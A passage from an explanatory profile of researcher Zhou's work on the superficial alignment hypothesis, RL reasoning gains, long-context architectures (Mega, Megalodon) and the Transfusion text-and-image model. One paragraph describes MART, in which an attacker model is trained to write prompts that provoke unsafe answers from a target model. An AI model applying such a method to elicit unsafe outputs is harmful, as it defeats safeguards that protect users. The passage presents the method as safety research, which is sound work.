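New facts are harder to explain that way. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after a model's pretraining data ended, and fine-tuned the model on a question and answer about each. Its accuracy on different questions, which required combining the event with another fact, rose from 12 to 37 per cent. A copy first trained on multi-step reasoning rose from 27 to 55 per cent. Fine-tuning can therefore add knowledge, but LIMA's hypothesis is about what it usually does when developers make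 an assistant, and few developers use it to teach a model about recent events.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They froze all of Llama 2 except the last layer, which converts the network's final vector into a score for each token, and trained that layer to imitate Llama-2-chat. This training could change which words the model chose but not how it processed the preceding text. It removed all the toxic and unsafe answers in their tests and, on average, recovered 58 per cent of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78 per cent of its gain in truthfulness.

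In one of their examples, both models were asked for the cost of some pastries. The model with the new last layer set out its working as neatly as the chat model did, but it added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694.

### A version of the hypothesis in bits

Part of this dispute is about words, since LIMA didn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring how much information someone has to add to a model before it can do a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, they define

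$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the score when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of new parameters, so the measure puts LIMA's fine-tuning, URIAL's prompting and methods such as LoRA on one scale. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when it can use a pretrained model.

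Some of the programs were tiny. One of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K. None of the pretrained models tested had scored above 29.6 per cent without help. These lengths are upper bounds, because nobody can compute the true minimum, and they exclude the code of standard software libraries.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count this as support for the hypothesis and argue that it answers both earlier critiques. A short program can produce most of the improvement in a model's performance even if the last few points need far more data. And training only the last layer, as Chen and colleagues did, is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so its failures don't show that the model needed more than a superficial change.

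The drawback is that the hypothesis now claims much less. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't specify how short a program must be or how high it must score, and their definition allows post-training (all the training after pretraining) to add a lot. Their own results suggest that it does. The best score they could get from the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 82.8 per cent from the post-trained version. Some of that gap may exist because the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

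### Reasoning learned through reinforcement learning

LIMA appeared before developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach reasoning. In the usual method, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This clearly improves results, but researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or becomes more reliable on those it could already solve occasionally.

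Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 1 per cent, that chance is 92 per cent over 256 attempts. A pretrained model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can therefore catch up with its trained version over many, and several studies have found that it does. Training can even reduce the number of problems a model ever solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes this to problems that the pretrained model rarely solves, where training may commit the model to a wrong approach before it produces a correct attempt.

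Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where the gains from reinforcement learning come from. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent on single attempts at 120 problems from AIME, a competition for strong school students. They then generated answers with the pretrained model, substituting the trained model's token only where the two models' most likely tokens differed. Replacing about 4 per cent of tokens in this way raised the pretrained model's accuracy to 18.4 per cent.

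Training again changed only a few tokens, as in Lin and colleagues' result, but this doesn't show that its effect is superficial. Some of the gain did come from what looks like pure style, since making the pretrained model begin with the word "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent. Most of the gain came from later choices, however, and it wasn't reproduced by inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules or by a sampling method that favours answers already likely under the pretrained model.

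*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the limits found so far come from the standard training method. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets no signal to learn from, so training doesn't help with the problems that need new ideas. The paper proposes a curriculum that orders the training problems so the model can build up to the hard ones.

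Results over many attempts also need careful interpretation. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time.

Whether the strong reading holds depends on what counts as an ability. If solving a problem once in a hundred attempts counts, reinforcement learning often adds little. But someone who asks once needs the right answer the first time, and by that standard the strong reading is wrong. The weak reading has held up well, at least for single exchanges.

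### Zhou's later work on aligning models

Three months after LIMA, Zhou co-authored *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), led by Xian Li at Meta, which addressed the labour of writing examples. Li and colleagues treated passages of web text as answers and trained a model to write an instruction that each might answer. The model then graded the resulting pairs, and they fine-tuned it on the best ones and repeated the grading with the improved model. Adding more ungraded pairs didn't help, but adding more highly graded ones did. This qualifies LIMA's finding that performance stops improving with more data. Although more Stack Exchange answers hadn't helped in LIMA, more good examples from varied sources could.

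*MART* (2023), with Suyu Ge as first author and Zhou as second, addressed safety, a weakness of LIMA. One model writes prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers from another. After each round, the attacking model trains on the prompts that worked, and the target model trains on safe answers to them. The target's rate of unsafe answers fell by up to 84.7 per cent after four rounds, while its helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed about the same.

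Zhou also co-authored a 2024 paper on pre-instruction-tuning, which trains a model on questions and answers before training it on documents containing new facts. Models trained in this order learned more from the documents than models trained on the documents first.

### Zhou's public statements

In the July 2023 talk, Zhou asked which form of data best teaches code, mathematics and reasoning, and how developers could find new kinds of examples automatically, perhaps even after a model is in use. Zhou also wanted to compare how many examples fine-tuning and reinforcement learning need. Evaluation was another concern because checking whether specialised answers are true takes experts, and Zhou expected this to remain a problem as models grow stronger.

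These questions concern alignment in LIMA's sense. Zhou is not known to have discussed AI risk or governance in any talk, post or interview. Zhou's other known views on alignment come from co-authored papers, which don't establish Zhou's own position on either subject.

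## What did Zhou contribute to model design and multimodal models?

Zhou helped design networks that process long inputs more efficiently than a Transformer, and jointly led the work on Transfusion, which trains one network to write text and generate images. Researchers were still building on Transfusion in 2026, though usually with newer parts.

### Why long inputs are expensive

The computation attention requires grows with the square of a text's length. For 1,000 tokens, a layer makes a million comparisons between positions. For 4,000 tokens it makes 16 million, and for 32,000 tokens about a billion. A causal mask rules out roughly half of these comparisons, but the number still grows at the same rate. In *Megalodon*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 7-billion-parameter model, for which a training step on one text of a million tokens takes over 100 times as long as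 a step on 256 texts of 4,000 tokens, although the total amount of text is the same.

Zhou worked on this problem with Xuezhe Ma, a frequent co-author during the PhD. Their first design was *Luna* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2021), on which Zhou was the fourth of seven authors. It gives the network a short extra sequence of vectors, for example 16, which attend to the whole text and condense it. Each position in the text then attends to these vectors instead of to all the other positions. With 4,000 tokens, this takes two rounds of 64,000 comparisons instead of 16 million.

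On inputs of about that length, Luna trained 5.5 times as fast as a Transformer and used a tenth of the memory. On the Long Range Arena, a set of five tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, Luna averaged 61.5 per cent, compared with 59.2 per cent for a Transformer. But the version of Luna that generates text has to process positions one after another, which is a serious drawback when training a language model.

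Mega took a different approach, based on an old statistical tool called the exponential moving average. Zhou was the second author and contributed equally with Ma. Attention has no built-in preference for nearby words, so it has to learn from data which positions matter. A moving average does favour recent inputs. It keeps a running summary $y_t$ and updates it with each new input $x_t$:

$$y_t = \alpha\, x_t + (1-\alpha)\, y_{t-1}$$

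If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the current token has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, and the one before that 1/8. In *Mega*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2022) let the network learn many such averages with different rates of decay, and calculated attention's queries and keys from them. Attention then compares positions together with their recent context.

The moving averages also allowed Mega to reduce the computation needed for attention. It can split a text into chunks and apply attention only within each one, while the moving average carries some information across the boundaries. Splitting 32,000 tokens into eight chunks of 4,000 reduces the number of comparisons from about a billion to 128 million, and with the chunk size fixed, computation grows only in proportion to length. Mega averaged 88.2 per cent on the Long Range Arena, slightly ahead of S4, another design for long sequences, which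 averaged 85.9 per cent. However, chunked attention still performed worse than full attention, and nobody had tried Mega at the scale of a large language model.

### Megalodon and the comparison with Llama 2

Megalodon was that attempt. Zhou, listed last, shared equal credit with Ma and Xiaomeng Yang. The main change was to give the moving average complex numbers. In simplified form, the running summary $h_t$ becomes

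$$h_t = e^{i\theta}\left(\alpha\, x_t + (1-\alpha\delta)\, h_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a learned number that adjusts how quickly old inputs fade, as in Mega. The new factor $e^{i\theta}$ rotates the summary by an angle $\theta$ at every step. A token's influence could only fade in each of Mega's averages, but in Megalodon it can also rise and fall as it fades. With an angle of 90 degrees, for example, inputs four steps apart line up again. Megalodon also changes how the network normalises its vectors, to keep training stable at a large scale.

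Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Megalodon on the same 2 trillion tokens as Llama 2, with attention in chunks of 4,096 tokens. Its final training loss was 1.70, compared with 1.75 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 1.67 for the 13-billion-parameter version. It beat the smaller Llama 2 on nine of ten standard benchmarks and tied on the other. Megalodon trained about 6 per cent slower than Llama 2 on sequences of 4,000 tokens, but 32 per cent faster on sequences of 32,000.

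The comparison is fairly well controlled, except that Megalodon's training sequences were eight times as long as Llama 2's, so some of its advantage may come from having more text to draw on.

The paper's title includes the phrase "unlimited context length", and Megalodon's perplexity kept falling as its context grew to 2 million tokens. That means it benefits from distant text, but not that it can find a particular fact there. When they presented Gecko in 2026, Ma and colleagues reported that Megalodon's loss rises near chunk edges and that it retrieves information poorly from outside the current chunk. Gecko lets each chunk attend to the previous one and adds a fixed-size memory for older text. It reached a loss of 1.68 and could retrieve information from texts about four times as long as its attention window.

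### How Transfusion combines text and images

A language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, but the values that make up an image are continuous. Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, dealt with this by replacing each piece of an image with an entry from a fixed codebook, so that an ordinary language model could predict images as if they were text. This loses detail. Diffusion models keep the continuous values. They learn to remove noise from images, and generate a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up step by step. (FlowSeq, from Zhou's doctoral years, also turned random noise into a whole output, in that case a translation.)

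In Transfusion, Zhou and colleagues put both methods in one Transformer. The paper has ten authors, with Zhou and Lili Yu as joint first authors.

Suppose a photo's caption, "A corgi asleep on a blue sofa", makes eight tokens. A separate network, an autoencoder, compresses the photo from 256 × 256 pixels to a 32 × 32 grid with eight numbers at each point. Grouping the grid into 2 × 2 blocks gives 256 patches, which go into the sequence from left to right and top to bottom. One marker token comes before the patches and another after them, so the whole example has 8 + 1 + 256 + 1 = 266 positions.

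Before the patches reach the Transformer, the training program adds noise. It picks a random step $t$ out of 1,000 and mixes the compressed image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

As $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost one to almost zero. At step 500, the image and the noise each have a weight of about 0.71.

The Transformer then processes all the positions in a single pass. In the caption, it predicts each next token. In the image, it predicts the noise. The training loss is a weighted sum of the two errors:

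$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPM}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPM}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise, and $c$ is whatever precedes the image, here the caption. Zhou and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5. If the text loss were 2.0 and the image loss 0.2, the total would be 3.0. Each update changes the shared parameters to reduce both losses.

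Transfusion uses different attention masks for text and images. Text keeps the usual causal mask, so the model can't copy the token it has to predict. Image patches have no natural order, and the model can't simply copy the answer from later patches, because they are noisy too. Transfusion therefore lets all the patches of an image attend to each other and to everything before the image. In a model with 760 million parameters, this reduced FID from 61.3 to 20.3 compared with using a causal mask throughout. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

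The model generates text one token at a time until it produces the marker that opens an image. The program then adds 256 patches of pure noise, which the model denoises together over 250 steps. Afterwards, the program adds the closing marker and the model goes back to generating text.

In a fifth of the training pairs, the image comes before the caption, which teaches the model to describe images. These images are noisy, sometimes too noisy to recognise. Limiting their noise to the first half of the range raised the smaller model's caption score from 25.4 to 29.4 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people.

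### Transfusion against Chameleon

For a controlled comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained both kinds of model at several sizes on the same data, with image encoders that differed only in whether they used a codebook. The largest had 7 billion parameters and trained on half a trillion tokens and patches. From the trend across sizes, the researchers also estimated how much training compute Transfusion needs to match the largest Chameleon model:

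| Measure | Transfusion | Chameleon | Compute needed to match Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 7.72 | 8.41 | 49% |
| Accuracy on Llama 2's text benchmarks | 61.5 | 59.1 | 60% |
| Captioning (CIDEr) | 27.2 | 18.0 | 22% |
| Image quality (FID, lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 3% |
| Match between image and prompt (CLIP) | 25.5 | 24.3 | 32% |

Transfusion's largest advantage is in image quality, where it needed about a thirty-fourth of the compute to match Chameleon. Its advantage on text is harder to interpret, because both models handle text in the same way. In a smaller experiment, adding images to a text-only model raised its perplexity from 10.1 to 10.4 with Transfusion's method and to 11.8 with Chameleon's. But just over half of Chameleon's increase came from changes to the network that keep its training stable, not from the image tokens. The text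 results therefore don't isolate the effect of the codebook from the other differences between the two methods.

Zhou and colleagues then replaced the simple layers that carry patches into and out of the Transformer with parts of a U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models. FID in the 760-million-parameter model improved from 20.3 to 16.7. The U-Net also allowed much heavier image compression. With only 16 patches per image instead of 256, FID was 16.1, perhaps because the model trained on far more images for the same number of patches. However, its text performance got worse, with perplexity rising from 10.3 to 11.4.

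The largest model has 7.3 billion parameters, including the U-Net, and was trained on a trillion text tokens and about as many image patches. The table compares its results with published results for other models. GenEval tests whether an image matches its prompt.

| Model | Text accuracy | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfusion | 66.1 | 6.78 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.3 | – | – |
| Chameleon 7B | 67.1 | 26.74 | 0.39 |
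| DeepFloyd | – | 6.66 | 0.61 |
| SDXL | – | – | 0.55 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | – | – | 0.68 |

Transfusion almost matched Llama 2 on text after training on half as many text tokens, and it was close to the better image generators of the time. These models trained on different data, so this comparison is looser than the one above. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, trained on machine-written captions, which are known to raise GenEval scores.

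In a final experiment inspired by LIMA, the researchers fine-tuned the model on only 8,000 examples of image editing, a task not included in its pretraining. The model could then follow instructions such as replacing a tomato with an olive. They judged the results by looking at examples and reported no score.

### Giving images their own weights

In Transfusion, text and images share nearly all the parameters. Two later papers with Zhou as a co-author separated them.

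Zhou was the sixth of eleven authors on *Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The model has a separate copy of the weights in every layer for each kind of data, while attention still covers the whole sequence. This adds parameters, but each token or patch uses only one copy, so the computation per position stays the same. When trained with Transfusion's method, a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind matched the standard version on images with a third of the training compute.

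*LMFusion* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024), with Zhou as third of seven authors, used the same separation to avoid training on text again. It started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, copied that model's weights for use on images, and trained only the copy. The original weights stayed frozen, so the model kept Llama 3's scores on text. With half of Transfusion's training compute, it scored 38.3 on captioning, against Transfusion's 32.0. That compute figure leaves out the training of Llama 3 itself, on more than 15 trillion tokens, so LMFusion saves compute only when a trained language model already exists.

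### Spending less on easy content

CAT varies the number of patches used for each image. A plain sky and a page of small print normally get the same number, though the sky needs far fewer. Shen and colleagues, with Zhou as last author, built one autoencoder that can shrink an image's height and width by a factor of 8, 16 or 32. A language model picks the factor from a description of the image, so the method works even when the image doesn't exist yet. Using a description rather than file size also helps avoid spending too many patches on details such as a zebra's stripes, which make a large file but in which viewers hardly notice small errors. Viewers do notice errors in faces and writing. On a standard image-generation test, CAT produced better images than fixed compression for the same training compute, and generated them at an 18.5 per cent higher rate.

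The Byte Latent Transformer applies a similar idea to text. Zhou was the seventh of its fourteen authors. Pagnoni and colleagues did away with the fixed vocabulary of tokens and grouped bytes into patches of varying length. A small language model reads the text first and calculates how uncertain each next byte is:

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p(x_i = v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})$$

A new patch begins where this entropy exceeds a threshold. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is hard to predict and forms its own patch. The "e" is also hard to predict and starts another patch, which runs to the end of the name because the remaining bytes are easy to predict. The large Transformer runs once per patch, so it does little computation on predictable text, while two small networks convert bytes to patches and back. At up to 8 billion parameters, the design matched Llama 3 with equal training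 compute. It could also use up to 50 per cent less compute when generating text, with slightly lower scores.

### How others have used Transfusion's recipe

Later models have mostly kept Transfusion's combination of next-token prediction for text and a denoising method for images. BAGEL, an open model from 2025, allows full attention within each image (*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, 2025). It builds on the language model Qwen2.5 and uses a Mixture-of-Transformers design with separate weights for understanding and generation (*Planning with Unified Multimodal Models*, 2025).

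The most common change to Transfusion is replacing diffusion with flow matching, which Zhou and colleagues suggested trying. Flow matching mixes image and noise along a straight line, and the model learns to predict the direction from the noise to the image. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues generate images this way in 25 steps, whereas Transfusion took 250. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) also uses Transfusion with flow matching as its standard setup.

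Tong and colleagues, working at Meta and New York University, tested other parts of the recipe by training models from scratch. They replaced Transfusion's autoencoder with SigLIP 2, an image encoder trained to capture what a picture shows, and found that it worked better for understanding and generating images. Adding video without captions didn't harm the model's text predictions. They also found that as models grow, images need much more training data than text, which favours designs with separate weights.

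Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on one image encoder, because understanding depends on meaning while generation depends on fine detail. *Lance*, their ByteDance model for images and video, uses a separate encoder for each task. Tong and colleagues' evidence is directly relevant because they swapped encoders within the same setup, but their images were only 224 × 224 pixels, a size at which fine detail matters less.

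*TV2TV* (Han, Emad and colleagues, 2025) extended the recipe to video. As in LMFusion, the model has separate weights for text and video, and the text half starts from a pretrained Llama model. It alternates between writing what should happen next and generating a quarter of a second of video. TV2TV also fixed a weakness of Transfusion, in which later text and images have to draw on noisy versions of earlier images during training. It keeps a noisy and a clean copy of each piece of video, and lets later positions attend only to the clean one. On video game footage, people preferred its output to that of a comparable model without the written steps 91 per cent of the time.

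The hybrid approach has rivals. Fu and colleagues list Emu3.5 among the models that still turn everything into tokens and predict them in order, as Chameleon did. *Omni-Diffusion* (2026) uses a form of diffusion for text as well. It hides random tokens of text, speech and images, and trains one model to fill them in with a single loss. *OneFlow* (2025) generates text and images concurrently instead of switching between them. Its developers built it on Transfusion's code, and thank Zhou and five others for writing that code.
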